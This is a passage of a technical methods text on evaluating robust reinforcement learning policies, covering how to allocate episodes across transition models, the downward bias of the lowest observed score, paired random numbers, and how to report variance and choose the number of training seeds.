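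$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

Running more episodes per model reduces only the second term. The results below use $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 3$ and 1,000 episodes in total.

| Models | Episodes per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.33 |

If changing the model takes no extra work, it is best to use a new model for every episode. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) sets up its real-world tests this way, with one outcome for each randomly drawn environment.

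A tester who uses ten models and treats the 1,000 episodes as independent would report a standard error of about 0.10, less than a third of the correct value. Episodes that share a model are partly redundant. If $\lambda = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ is the share of the total variance that comes from the model, then $n$ episodes in one model are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\lambda}$$

independent ones. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives this formula for a language-model agent whose tools sometimes fail, when several episodes share the same schedule of failures. Here $\lambda$ is 0.1, so 100 episodes in one model are worth about nine, and the whole test is worth about 92. The simplest way to get a correct standard error is to compute one mean per model and divide the standard deviation of those means by $\sqrt{K}$.

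Changing the model often does cost something, for example when the tester has to rebuild a simulator or refit a physical robot. If a new model costs as much as $c$ episodes, a budget of $B$ episodes pays for $K = B/(c+n)$ models. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)(c+n)$$

which is lowest at

$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

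rounded to a whole number of at least 1. With the same $\sigma$ and $\tau$ and a cost of 25 episodes per model, the best choice is 15 episodes in each of 25 models, for a standard error of 0.25. One episode per model would give 0.51, because most of the budget would go on changing models, and 100 per model would give 0.37. The best $n$ doesn't depend on the budget, so a tester with more money should buy more models and keep the number of episodes in each the same.

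To use this rule, the tester needs estimates of $\tau$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot test with at least two episodes per model. The variance of the observed means is about $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so the tester subtracts $\sigma^2/n$ to estimate $\tau^2$. Sakib does the equivalent with eight episodes under each of eight failure schedules. The subtraction can give a negative number, which Sakib replaces with zero. If the schedules make no difference, this replacement makes the estimated $\lambda$ about 0.03 too high on average.

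### What a fixed mesh changes

A mesh always uses the same models, so repeating the test only changes the episode noise. The $\tau^2/K$ term disappears, and the variance of the mesh average is $\sigma^2/(Kn)$. But the mesh average can still differ from the average over the whole range, and running more episodes doesn't reduce this coverage error.

If the fast machine's breaking probability is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, its true average return is 7.57. A mesh at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 7.61, an error of 0.04. Three random draws would give a standard error of 0.31 even with no episode noise. The mesh does much better because the return changes smoothly with a single parameter. This advantage disappears when there are too many parameters for a fine mesh, whereas the standard error for random draws is $\tau/\sqrt{K}$ however many parameters vary.

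The best mesh for estimating the average return may be poor for finding the worst case. If the tester divides the range into three equal parts and uses their midpoints, the error in the average falls to 0.004. But the lowest return on this mesh is 6.96, while the true minimum is 6.71, at the end of the range.

A mesh average is also far more precise than the return at any single point. RRLS runs five episodes at each of 1,000 points, so the standard error from episode noise is about 0.014 standard deviations of a single episode's return for the average, compared with 0.45 for one point.

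### How many random models for the worst case?

For the worst case, the tester can draw models at random and report the lowest return. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, calculated how many draws this takes, in work on control systems with uncertain parameters. Assume for now that the tester knows the return in each drawn model exactly. With confidence $1-\delta$, at most a share $\eta$ of all models are worse than the worst one seen if

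$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\eta)\right)}$$

For 95% confidence and a share of 5%, this gives 59 models. The guarantee can fail only if every draw misses the worst 5% of models. The probability of that is $0.95^K$, which drops below 0.05 at $K = 59$. For 99% confidence and a share of 1%, the number is 459. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) states the result for both minimums and maximums, and shows that no smaller number is enough when the returns have a continuous distribution.

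The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the size of the uncertainty set, but the guarantee is weak because it doesn't limit how bad the unseen models are. Suppose a policy returns 8 in 99.9% of models and 0 in the rest. A test with 59 models gives a minimum return of 8 about 94% of the time. The guarantee holds, since only 0.1% of models are worse, but the true worst-case return is 0. Ruling this out requires something like the slope limit in the previous section.

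"At most 5% of models" also means 5% under the distribution that the tester drew from. Suppose a policy for the RobustRLlib pushing arm, whose link masses range from 0.03 to 32 times normal, fails only when the masses, all scaled together, are below 0.1 times normal. About 0.2% of draws fall below that limit if they are uniform in mass, but 17% do if they are uniform on a logarithmic scale. A tester who drew uniformly in mass could correctly report that at most 5% of models are worse than the worst one seen, even if the policy fails in every arm below the limit. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu argue for uniform draws using two worst-case criteria, but the result still depends on which scale the draws are uniform on.

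Estimating the share of models that fall below a required return takes more models than estimating the worst case. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016), which describes a software package for control engineers, uses the formula above for worst-case estimates and the Chernoff bound for the probability of meeting a given level. The usual form of that bound is Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 1. Under this bound, 738 models are enough to estimate the share of failing models to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with 59 for the worst-case estimate.

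The tester can also ignore the lowest few returns, so that one unusual model doesn't decide the result. Keeping the same 5% guarantee for the second-lowest return takes 93 models. Chen and Zhou give the general formula, but their numerical example greatly understates how many extra draws discarding requires. They report over 99.9% confidence that, after dropping the 100 most extreme of 8,000 draws, at most 0.1% of cases are more extreme than the most extreme draw left. Their formula gives a confidence of practically zero, because the 100 dropped draws are already 1.25% of the sample.

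A tester who wants the guarantee for several policies at once can use the same models for all of them. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) uses a union bound over a finite list of designs, which replaces $1/\delta$ with $m/\delta$ for $m$ policies. For ten policies, the number of models rises only from 59 to 104. The guarantee then holds for whichever policy the tester picks after seeing the results.

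### When the returns are only estimates

Testers usually don't know a policy's exact return in each drawn model. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) extend the guarantee to this case in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. For each model, they compute a lower bound on the policy's performance that is wrong with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and they report the lowest of these bounds. With hundreds of models, a few bounds may be wrong, so in their theorem they treat a small number of models as failures and accept a slightly higher risk.

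With 300 sampled models, one can be 99% confident that at most 2.7% of all models give a return below the reported figure. If the returns were known exactly, this limit would be 1.5%. Discarding the five lowest results raises the limit from 2.7% to 5.2%, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. In the five benchmarks that used 300 models, the measured share of worse models was 0.2% to 0.5% with no results discarded. This is about what one would expect, because an average of $1/(K+1)$ of the models fall below the lowest of $K$ exact returns. The 2.7% limit is higher because it allows for unlucky draws.

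Schnitzer and colleagues computed their bounds from learned models, with up to a million simulated runs per environment. But any lower bound with a known confidence is sufficient. For returns between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound 0.5 below the observed mean after about 1,840 episodes. Testing 300 models would then take about 550,000 episodes.

### Comparing policies on the same models and random numbers

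To compare policies A and B, a tester can run both in the same models with the same random numbers. Under a single model, the difference between the two mean returns has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns in paired episodes. Separate random numbers give $\rho = 0$. If luck that helps A also tends to help B, then $\rho$ is positive and the difference is less noisy.

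In the machine example under high wear, the slow policy leads by 0.17. With separate random numbers for each policy, a tester needs about 600 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level. If the policies instead share two random numbers per step, one deciding whether a working machine breaks and the other whether a repair succeeds, the correlation is 0.49 and about 320 episodes of each are enough.

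Using the same seed doesn't guarantee this benefit. If one policy uses an extra random number, every later draw applies to a different event. Sakib avoids this by tying each draw to a particular event, such as the second call to a given tool for a given record, so the agent gets the same draw whatever else it has done. The correlation can also be negative, in which case pairing adds noise. For example, if a low number triggers both breakdowns and repairs, the same draw can repair a broken machine in one run and break a working one in the other.

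Over $K$ shared models, the variance of the difference between the two model averages is

$$\frac{\tau_D^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{Kn}$$

where $\tau_D$ is the standard deviation, between models, of the true difference $J(\pi_A,P) - J(\pi_B,P)$. A model that is hard for both policies contributes little to $\tau_D$. Suppose both policies have $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, and their true returns have a correlation of 0.9 across models. With ten models and 100 episodes in each, the standard error of the difference is 0.47 if each policy gets its own models. Sharing the models reduces it to 0.19, and sharing random numbers as well, with $\rho = 0.5$, reduces it to 0.17.

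Sharing models also changes the best split of the budget. The earlier rule now uses the ratio $\sigma/\tau$ for the difference between the policies, which is 6.7 here instead of 3. A comparison therefore needs fewer models, with more episodes in each, than an estimate of one policy's average.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain in a simulated economy, comparing government policies with and without a basic income over 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Treating the runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. So the tester also has to analyze the paired differences, because an ordinary two-sample test loses the gain. Sharma's seeds also controlled training, so the correlations may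 differ for frozen policies.

Some statistical procedures require independent trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which compares robot policies, describes a way to meet this requirement when all policies share the same starting conditions. For each condition, the tester keeps the score of one randomly chosen policy and discards the rest, which is half the data when there are two policies.

### Running more episodes where they matter most

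A tester who wants the worst return across a list of models doesn't need precise estimates for the models where the policy does well. A simple adaptive test runs a few episodes on every model, drops those that are clearly not the worst, and runs the remaining episodes on the others.

With 1,000 models and $\sigma = 1.5$ in each, estimating every mean return to within 0.5 simultaneously takes about 150 episodes per model by the normal approximation, or 150,000 in total. An adaptive test could start with 20 episodes per model, which estimates every mean return to within about 1.4. Any model whose estimated mean is more than 2.8 above the lowest can't be the worst, as long as all the intervals hold. If 100 models remain, another 140 episodes in each reduce their error to 0.5, for a total of 34,000. These numbers use a union bound over both rounds because the tester looks at the data twice. The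 saving depends on how the returns are distributed, and if all 1,000 models have similar returns, the first round eliminates none.

To get a model average from such a test, the tester should first average the episodes within each model and then average those means with equal weight. Pooling all the episodes would give too low a mean, because in this example the 100 worst models make up 10% of the list but account for 47% of the episodes.

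The best way to estimate an average over a fixed list of models is to run episodes in each model in proportion to the standard deviation of its returns, regardless of their mean. If 900 models have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 have a standard deviation of 5, this allocation needs 42% fewer episodes than an equal split to reach the same precision. The tester has to estimate the standard deviations along the way, and an estimate from a small first batch can be too low for a noisy model.

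The same idea applies within a single model. Early rewards count more in a discounted return, so Poiani and colleagues run many short episodes and only a few full-length ones. They divide the total reward at each step by the number of episodes that reached it, which keeps the estimate unbiased as long as at least one episode runs to the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a horizon of 100 steps and a large budget, Hoeffding's interval is less than half as wide as it would be if every episode ran for 100 steps. They fix the episode lengths in advance, while *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) adapts them to the estimated variances and covariances of the rewards, adding a margin because those estimates may be too low.

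## Is the lowest observed score a fair estimate of the worst case?

Benchmarks usually average a few episodes in each transition model and report the lowest average as the worst-case return. Suppose a policy's true return is exactly 100 in every model, and each average has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5. The lowest average then tends to be well below 100:

| Number of models | Expected lowest score |
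|---|---|
| 10 | 92.3 |
| 100 | 87.5 |
| 1,000 | 83.8 |

The models in these tests are equally hard, so the lowest score comes from the model with the unluckiest episodes. Testing more models gives more chances for bad luck, which tends to push the lowest score down.

### Why the minimum comes out too low

Let $J_i$ be the true return in model $i$ and $\hat J_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. The lowest estimate can't be higher than any particular estimate, so for every $i$

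$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j \hat J_j\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_i\right] = J_i$$

This includes the worst model, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j \hat J_j\right] \le \min_i J_i$$

The proof doesn't require independent or normal errors. Van Hasselt proves the corresponding result for maxima in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) and shows that the bias is zero only if the truly best option always has the best estimate. Fox, Pakman and Tishby use the same inequality in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) to explain errors in Q-learning, a training method that repeatedly picks the action with the lowest estimated cost.

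The size of the bias depends on how many models are close to the worst one. If one model has a true return of 100 and the other 999 have 130, the lowest score almost always comes from the worst model, and the bias nearly disappears.

The bias doesn't cancel out when a tester compares policies. If two policies both have a true return of 100 in all 1,000 models, but the standard error of each score is 5 for one policy and 10 for the other, their lowest observed scores will be 83.8 and 67.6 on average. The second policy looks much less robust only because its scores are noisier.

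The tester can also misidentify the worst model when some models' scores are noisier than others. Suppose ten models each have a true return of 95 with a standard error of 1, and ten others each have 100 with a standard error of 5. The lowest score comes from one of the easier, noisier models about 63% of the time. The noisy search on Ant that Zouitine and colleagues reported may be a similar case.

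Using the same random numbers in every model can reduce the bias without extra episodes. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 between models, the expected lowest score over 1,000 models rises from 83.8 to 88.5, because error shared by all the models doesn't affect which one scores lowest.

### Incomplete search pushes the other way

The lowest score can also be too high, because the worst model may not be among those tested. Let $k$ be the model with the lowest estimate and $J_{\text{worst}}$ the true worst-case return over the whole uncertainty set. The total error is

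$$\hat J_k - J_{\text{worst}} = (\hat J_k - J_k) + \left(J_k - \min_i J_i\right) + \left(\min_i J_i - J_{\text{worst}}\right)$$

The first part is luck in the episodes of model $k$, and it is negative on average. The second is the error from picking the wrong tested model, and the third is the error from leaving the worst model out of the test. Neither the second nor the third can be negative. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the split between luck and a wrong pick for experiments that choose the best of several treatments.

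Suppose the true return is 100 in every tested model but 90 in a model that the test missed. With ten tested models, the expected lowest observed score is 92.3, which is 2.3 above the true worst case. With 1,000 tested models that still don't include the missed one, it is 83.8, which is 6.2 below the true worst case. If the missed model's true return were 50, both scores would be far too high.

The tester can't tell from the score alone which error is larger. Running new episodes in model $k$ shows how much of the low score was luck. To estimate how much lower the return could be in untested models, the tester needs to test more models, search better or have a limit on how quickly the return can change between models.

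No study seems to have measured the bias of the minimum in robust reinforcement learning benchmarks. The closest work is *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which chooses an algorithm's settings by their lowest score across several environments. It repeats the choice on 10,000 resampled datasets, averaging three runs for each mean, which measures how much the conclusions vary, not the bias. Its environments are also separate tasks, such as Cartpole and Mountain Car, rather than one task with different dynamics.

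### Averaging over seeds before or after the minimum

As the first section showed with two policies, averaging over training seeds before taking the minimum can give 6 where averaging each seed's minimum gives 4. The first figure can never be lower than the second. For policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ from $m$ seeds,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \min_P J(\pi_s, P) \le \min_P \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} J(\pi_s, P)$$

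The left side is the average of each policy's worst-case return, which matters to someone who will deploy a single policy. The right side is the group's lowest average return under any one model. It would suit a fleet of robots that run policies from different seeds and all face the same conditions.

Noise lowers the estimate more when the tester takes each seed's minimum before averaging over seeds. Suppose ten seeds all yield policies with a true return of 100 in each of 1,000 models, and the standard error is again 5 per policy and model. Averaging over seeds first cuts the standard error to 1.6, and the expected minimum is 94.9. Taking each seed's minimum first gives an expected average of 83.8. Adding seeds doesn't correct this error, but it does shrink the average's standard error, which is 0.6 with ten seeds, so the wrong answer looks more precise.

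In their M2TD3 tables, Tanabe and colleagues take each policy's minimum score, then report the mean and standard error of these minimums over ten training runs. A plot in the same paper marks the "worst average value", which appears to be the lowest point on the curve after averaging over seeds. The plot and the tables can therefore give different worst cases for the same policies.

It is unclear whether RRLS averages scores before or after taking the minimum. The main text describes scores averaged over ten seeds and five episodes per seed "for each transition kernel", which suggests that Zouitine and colleagues averaged first. Their appendix describes worst-case scores averaged over ten runs, which suggests that they took the minimum first. SuReLI's code page explains how to build the set of test models but doesn't make clear how to combine the returns.

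Whether we average over seeds before or after taking the minimum greatly affects the possible bias. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the return between episodes. If all 1,000 models were equally hard, five episodes per model would make each policy's minimum too low by about $1.45\sigma$. Averaging over the ten seeds first would reduce this bias to about $0.46\sigma$, if the policies didn't differ. With 30 episodes per model, as in Tanabe and colleagues' evaluation, the bias would be $0.59\sigma$. The real biases are probably smaller, because returns differ a lot between models in these benchmarks.

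### Scoring the worst model on fresh episodes

The simplest correction is to use one batch of episodes to choose the worst model and a new batch to score it:

1. Run a batch of episodes in every model.
2. Pick the model with the lowest average.
3. Run new episodes in that model only, and report their average.

The new episodes were not used to choose the model, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the return in that model. But the chosen model may not be the worst one, in which case the score is, on average, higher than the worst-case return. The table shows the expected scores for ten models when both batches have a standard error of 5.

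| True returns | True minimum | Lowest score in first batch | Score on fresh episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 100 | 100 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| One at 95, nine at 100 | 95 | 91.3 | 98.3 |
| One at 90, nine at 100 | 90 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| One at 80, nine at 100 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.3 |

Fresh episodes remove the bias when all the models are equally hard, but they increase it when one model has a true score of 90. In that case the tester picks the wrong model about a third of the time. Running four times as many episodes in the first batch would reduce this to under 2% and bring the expected fresh score to 90.2.

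Berman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to score it, did best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they differed greatly. Van Hasselt notes that no estimator can be unbiased for every set of true means when the errors are normally distributed, because the true maximum or minimum has a kink where two options tie.

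The number of options matters too. In van Hasselt's example of choosing the best internet ad, the total number of visitors was fixed and the ads had different click rates. The uncorrected estimate was the most accurate with 30 ads and the least accurate with 3,000, where each ad had far fewer visitors.

A fresh batch takes little extra computation in a simulator. If the first batch had 30 episodes in each of 1,000 models, another 1,000 episodes in the chosen model would add only 3%. If new episodes aren't available, the tester can split the existing ones, but that leaves fewer for choosing the model. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes choosing with one half and scoring with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results to reduce the variance.

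Van Hasselt suggests calculating both the uncorrected and the split-sample estimates, since close agreement makes both more credible. For a minimum, the uncorrected estimate is too low on average and the split-sample estimate is too high, so the true minimum over the tested models often lies between them. Neither estimate accounts for untested models.

### Confidence bounds that allow for the selection

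An ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score doesn't have 95% coverage. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains the same problem for the largest of several estimates. With ten equally hard models, the interval contains the lowest-scoring model's true return only about 78% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does.

A simultaneous bound allows for the possibility that any of the models scored low by chance. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a version that replaces the usual normal multiplier with a quantile of the largest of $n$ standard normal errors. For a one-sided 95% bound with 1,000 models, the multiplier rises from 1.64 to 3.88. If the lowest score is 83.8 and the standard error is 5, the upper bound on the worst return among the tested models is 103.2.

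The lower bound doesn't need this correction, however many models are tested. The tested model with the lowest true return has a 95% chance of scoring at most 1.64 standard errors above that return, and the lowest observed score is never higher than that model's score. The lower bound is therefore $83.8 - 8.2 = 75.6$. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum, 2004) uses the same asymmetry to estimate the largest expected loss under several probability models.

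Fresh episodes can give a much tighter upper bound. In the example with 1,000 models and 30 episodes each, a standard error of 5 means single-episode scores have a standard deviation of about 27. The average of 1,000 fresh episodes has a standard error of 0.87, so an average of 100 gives an upper bound of 101.4. This upper bound holds for the whole uncertainty set, while the lower bound of 75.6 applies only to the tested models.

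Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a correction that adjusts the interval to the amount of selection bias in the data. It works even when the estimates depend on each other, as they do when models share random numbers.

### Concentrating episodes on the worst models

The adaptive test in the previous section, which drops models that clearly aren't the worst, is a simple form of best-arm identification. An "arm" is one of the options being compared, here a transition model. For the same number of episodes, these methods are less likely to pick the wrong model. They also reduce the bias because the lowest-scoring models get the most episodes.

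Lesnevski and colleagues tested a version that screens out unlikely candidates over many rounds. They used it to price a financial option under 64 models of how security prices move together. With 30 rounds of screening, their method needed 4.5 to 43 times fewer samples than a standard method without screening. A simpler version with one round of screening used more than three times as many samples as the standard method when its first batch was far too large for the required precision.

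Many testers only need to know whether the worst case meets a required return. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, show that the best way to divide the episodes depends on whether it does. If a model falls below the requirement, nearly all episodes should go to the worst one. If every model passes, the tester has to check them all, and for normal returns with equal variance, the ideal number of episodes in each model is proportional to $1/(J_i - c)^2$, where $c$ is the required return. With a requirement of 90, a model at 92 needs 25 times as many episodes as one at 100.

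Showing that every model exceeds a threshold can take far more episodes than showing that one falls below it. If all 1,000 models have a true return of 100 and single episodes have a standard deviation of 27, a test with a 5% error rate needs at least about 40,000 episodes on average to establish that they all exceed 90. If one model has a true return of 80 instead, the same formula gives a minimum of about 40 episodes, not counting those needed to find that model.

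The tester doesn't know in advance which case applies, so Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy sampling. At each step, it uses the data so far to draw a plausible true return for each model, considering only draws in which at least one model fails the requirement. It then runs the next episode in the model with the lowest drawn return. In both cases, the division of episodes among the models approaches the ideal one in the long run.

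Pooling models with low scores can also tighten the upper bound on the minimum return. The worst return can't be higher than the average true return of any group of models, and the average score across several models is less noisy than the average score for one. The bound has to account for the tester choosing the group after seeing the scores.

### Quantiles and CVaR of noisy scores

A quantile or CVaR over the models depends less on one unlucky score than the minimum does, but noise still biases it. In the example with 1,000 equally hard models, the 5% quantile of the scores is about 91.8 and the mean of the lowest 5% is about 89.7, although both should be 100. The expected minimum keeps falling as the tester adds models, reaching 80.7 with 10,000, while the other two barely change. However, neither a quantile nor CVaR estimates the worst case, and both can look good when the policy fails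 in a small share of the models.

The bias arises because the scores are more spread out than the true returns. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds the same problem in tests of whether machine learning models work equally well for different groups of people, where sampling noise exaggerates the gaps between groups. It proposes an estimator that corrects for this.

A tester can make a similar correction by moving each score towards the overall mean. If the true returns have a standard deviation of 10 between models and each score has a standard error of 5, the scores have a standard deviation of 11.2. Multiplying each score's distance from the mean by 0.89 restores the correct spread. For normally distributed returns with a mean of 100, this raises the 5% quantile from 81.6 to its true value of 83.6. But it also raises a score of 0 to about 11, making a real failure look milder.

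Regression across models can reduce the noise by using the scores of similar models. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2015), in *Risk Estimation via Regression*, do this for financial losses under many scenarios. The mean squared error falls with more simulation until it reaches a floor set by the regression's bias. A tester could fit return as a smooth function of mass and friction. This needs no extra episodes, but a curve that is too smooth will smooth out a narrow dip in performance, which may be the worst case the test was meant to find.

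## How many training seeds are needed, and how should variance be reported?

The corrections in the previous section apply to the score of one frozen policy. Comparing training methods also requires multiple training runs per method, to measure how much the resulting policies vary from run to run.

### Why extra episodes can't replace seeds

Suppose the true scores of a method's policies have a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, and each policy's episode scores have a standard deviation of 3. With five seeds and 1,000 episodes per policy, the mean score has a standard error of 0.45, by the same formula as for models and episodes. A million episodes per policy would still leave it at 0.45, because nearly all the error comes from having only five policies. Ten seeds with 500 episodes each would lower it to 0.32 for the same total number of test episodes.

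Pooling the 5,000 episodes as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.045, a tenth of the correct value. Two equally good methods would appear significantly different about 85% of the time instead of 5%. As with models, the remedy is to reduce each policy to a single score. In RRLS, ten policies run 50,000 episodes on a three-parameter mesh, but the sample size for comparing methods is still ten.

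Even a correct analysis can mislead when there are few seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five training runs of the same algorithm on HalfCheetah, scoring each run by its last 100 evaluation episodes. The difference between the sets was significant, with a p-value of 0.031, meaning that two equal methods would differ at least this much only 3.1% of the time.

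### What a plus-or-minus can mean

Zouitine and colleagues report M2TD3's worst-case score on HumanoidStandup as 1.0 ± 3.32, over ten seeds. If 3.32 is the standard deviation, the same ten scores lead to all of these figures:

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much do policies from different seeds differ? | 3.32 |
| Standard error | How far off is the mean likely to be? | 1.05 |
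| 95% confidence interval | Where does the method's true mean lie? | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | The same, without assuming a normal distribution | about −1 to 3 |
| Tolerance interval | Where will 90% of the method's policies score, with 95% confidence? | about −8.5 to 10.5 |

For $m$ seeds with mean score $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s/\sqrt{m}$ is the standard error and $t$ is 2.26 for ten seeds and 4.30 for three. With more seeds, this interval shrinks toward a point, while the standard deviation and the tolerance interval approach fixed values that describe the spread of the method's scores across seeds.

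Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because they amount to confidence intervals with a low confidence level, and it is better to choose that level deliberately. With ten seeds, an interval of one standard error on each side of the sample mean contains the true mean only about 66% of the time.

To get a bootstrap interval, the tester draws ten scores from the original ten with replacement, takes their mean, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the means. This calculation requires the individual scores, so the table's bootstrap figure is an estimate that assumes they are roughly normal. For such scores, the bootstrap interval is on average about 18% narrower than the $t$ interval with ten seeds and 37% narrower with five, which makes it too narrow when there are few seeds.

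The tolerance interval in the table also assumes normal scores. Without that assumption, the range from the lowest to the highest score is a valid 90% tolerance interval only with at least 46 seeds. A lower limit alone requires only 29 seeds, by the formula that gave 59 models earlier. With ten seeds, up to 26% of the method's policies could be worse than the worst of those ten.

None of these figures shows the shape of the distribution. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, 1,000 times on the Mountain Car task. The mean return was about −425, but most policies scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250. A plot with one dot per seed would show both groups.

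If a plus-or-minus figure has no label, the reader can't convert it to another measure of spread. The 3.32 would correspond to a standard deviation of 10.5 if it were a standard error, and 4.6 if it were half the width of a 95% interval. Tanabe and colleagues report standard errors for M2TD3, while RRLS apparently reports standard deviations. With ten seeds, that difference alone makes the RRLS figures about 3.2 times as large.

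### Reporting episodes, models and seeds separately

A label such as "standard deviation" is still incomplete if it doesn't name what varied. Suppose a tester runs ten policies from one method for 20 episodes each in the same 100 models, and finds the following:

| Source of variation | Held fixed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Policy and model | 30 |
| Models | Policy | 10 |
| Seeds | Method and list of models | 8 |

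The first figure comes from the returns of single episodes. For the second, the tester takes one policy's mean return in each model, calculates the spread of these means and removes the part due to episode noise. The third is the spread of the ten policies' worst-case returns. If these returns average 60, the 95% confidence interval for the method is 54 to 66.

A standard error across models makes little sense when the models lie on a fixed mesh, because the mesh isn't a random sample. The lowest return, a few quantiles and the parameters of the worst model are more useful. The worst model may differ between policies trained with different seeds, so the report should give it for each one.

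Part of the spread between seeds can come from episode noise. If repeated tests of the same policy give worst-case returns with a standard deviation of 5, and the standard deviation across seeds is 8, as in the table, then training differences alone have a standard deviation of about 6.2, since $8^2 - 5^2 \approx 6.2^2$. Running more test episodes can reduce only the episode noise.

When policies are evaluated with shared random numbers, as with the common evaluation seed that Chen and colleagues use in RobustRLlib, 20 episodes that happen to be easy for one policy may be easy for all of them. The spread between training seeds then doesn't reflect the resulting error.

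### The HumanoidStandup comparison

Zouitine and colleagues report worst-case scores on HumanoidStandup of 0.04 ± 4.1 for domain randomization and 1.0 ± 3.32 for M2TD3. The paper calls the figures after the ± variances, but they are most likely standard deviations between training runs. M2TD3's unscaled spread is 24,317, and dividing it by the gap of 7,324 between M2TD3 and TD3 gives 3.32, so it can't be a variance, which would have to be divided by the square of that gap. An appendix also mentions standard deviations over ten independent repetitions.

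The standard error of the difference between the two methods is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.1^2 + 3.32^2}{10}} \approx 1.67$$

The observed difference is 0.96, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to 4.5, so the data don't show which method is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.96 at the 5% level, a tester would need

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(4.1^2 + 3.32^2)}{0.96^2} \approx 237$$

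seeds per method. This chance of detection is called the power of the test, and with ten seeds it is only about 9%. The observed difference would also have to exceed 3.5 to be significant, so a significant result would exaggerate a true difference of 0.96 almost fourfold.

The figure of 237 assumes that the observed difference is the true one, but that estimate is very uncertain. It is better to plan around the smallest difference that would matter to a user. Here 0.96 corresponds to about 7,000 points of return, a tenth of M2TD3's worst-case return.

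The same calculation for all five tasks shows how much the required number varies:

| Task | M2TD3 minus domain randomization | Standard error | Seeds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.10 | under 5 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.07 | 0.12 | about 250 |
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.33 | about 440 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.96 | 1.67 | 237 |
| Walker | 0.43 | 0.23 | about 23 |

M2TD3 leads domain randomization in four environments, but with ten seeds only its lead on Ant is clear. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the variance in many environments is too high to draw statistical conclusions.

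The average over the five tasks hides the problem. It is 1.0 ± 1.01 for M2TD3 and 0.52 ± 1.16 for domain randomization, but these spreads are simply the means of the five standard deviations. If the runs on different tasks are independent, the difference of 0.48 has a standard error of 0.34. Without HumanoidStandup the difference is 0.36, with a standard error of only 0.11, so one noisy task makes an otherwise clear result inconclusive. (Dropping it after seeing the results would not be a fair test.)

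The scaling is part of the cause. On HumanoidStandup, the unit is a gap of 7,324 with a standard error of about 9,300, so the unit itself is mostly noise. Using fixed reference returns, as RobustRLlib does, avoids this.

### Choosing the number of seeds in advance

Colas and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which uses a small pilot to estimate each method's standard deviation and then calculates how many seeds would reliably reveal a difference of a given size. Their example compares two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. With five seeds per version, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. They calculated that a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19%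 of the time with ten. A two-sided test would miss it about 31% of the time with ten.

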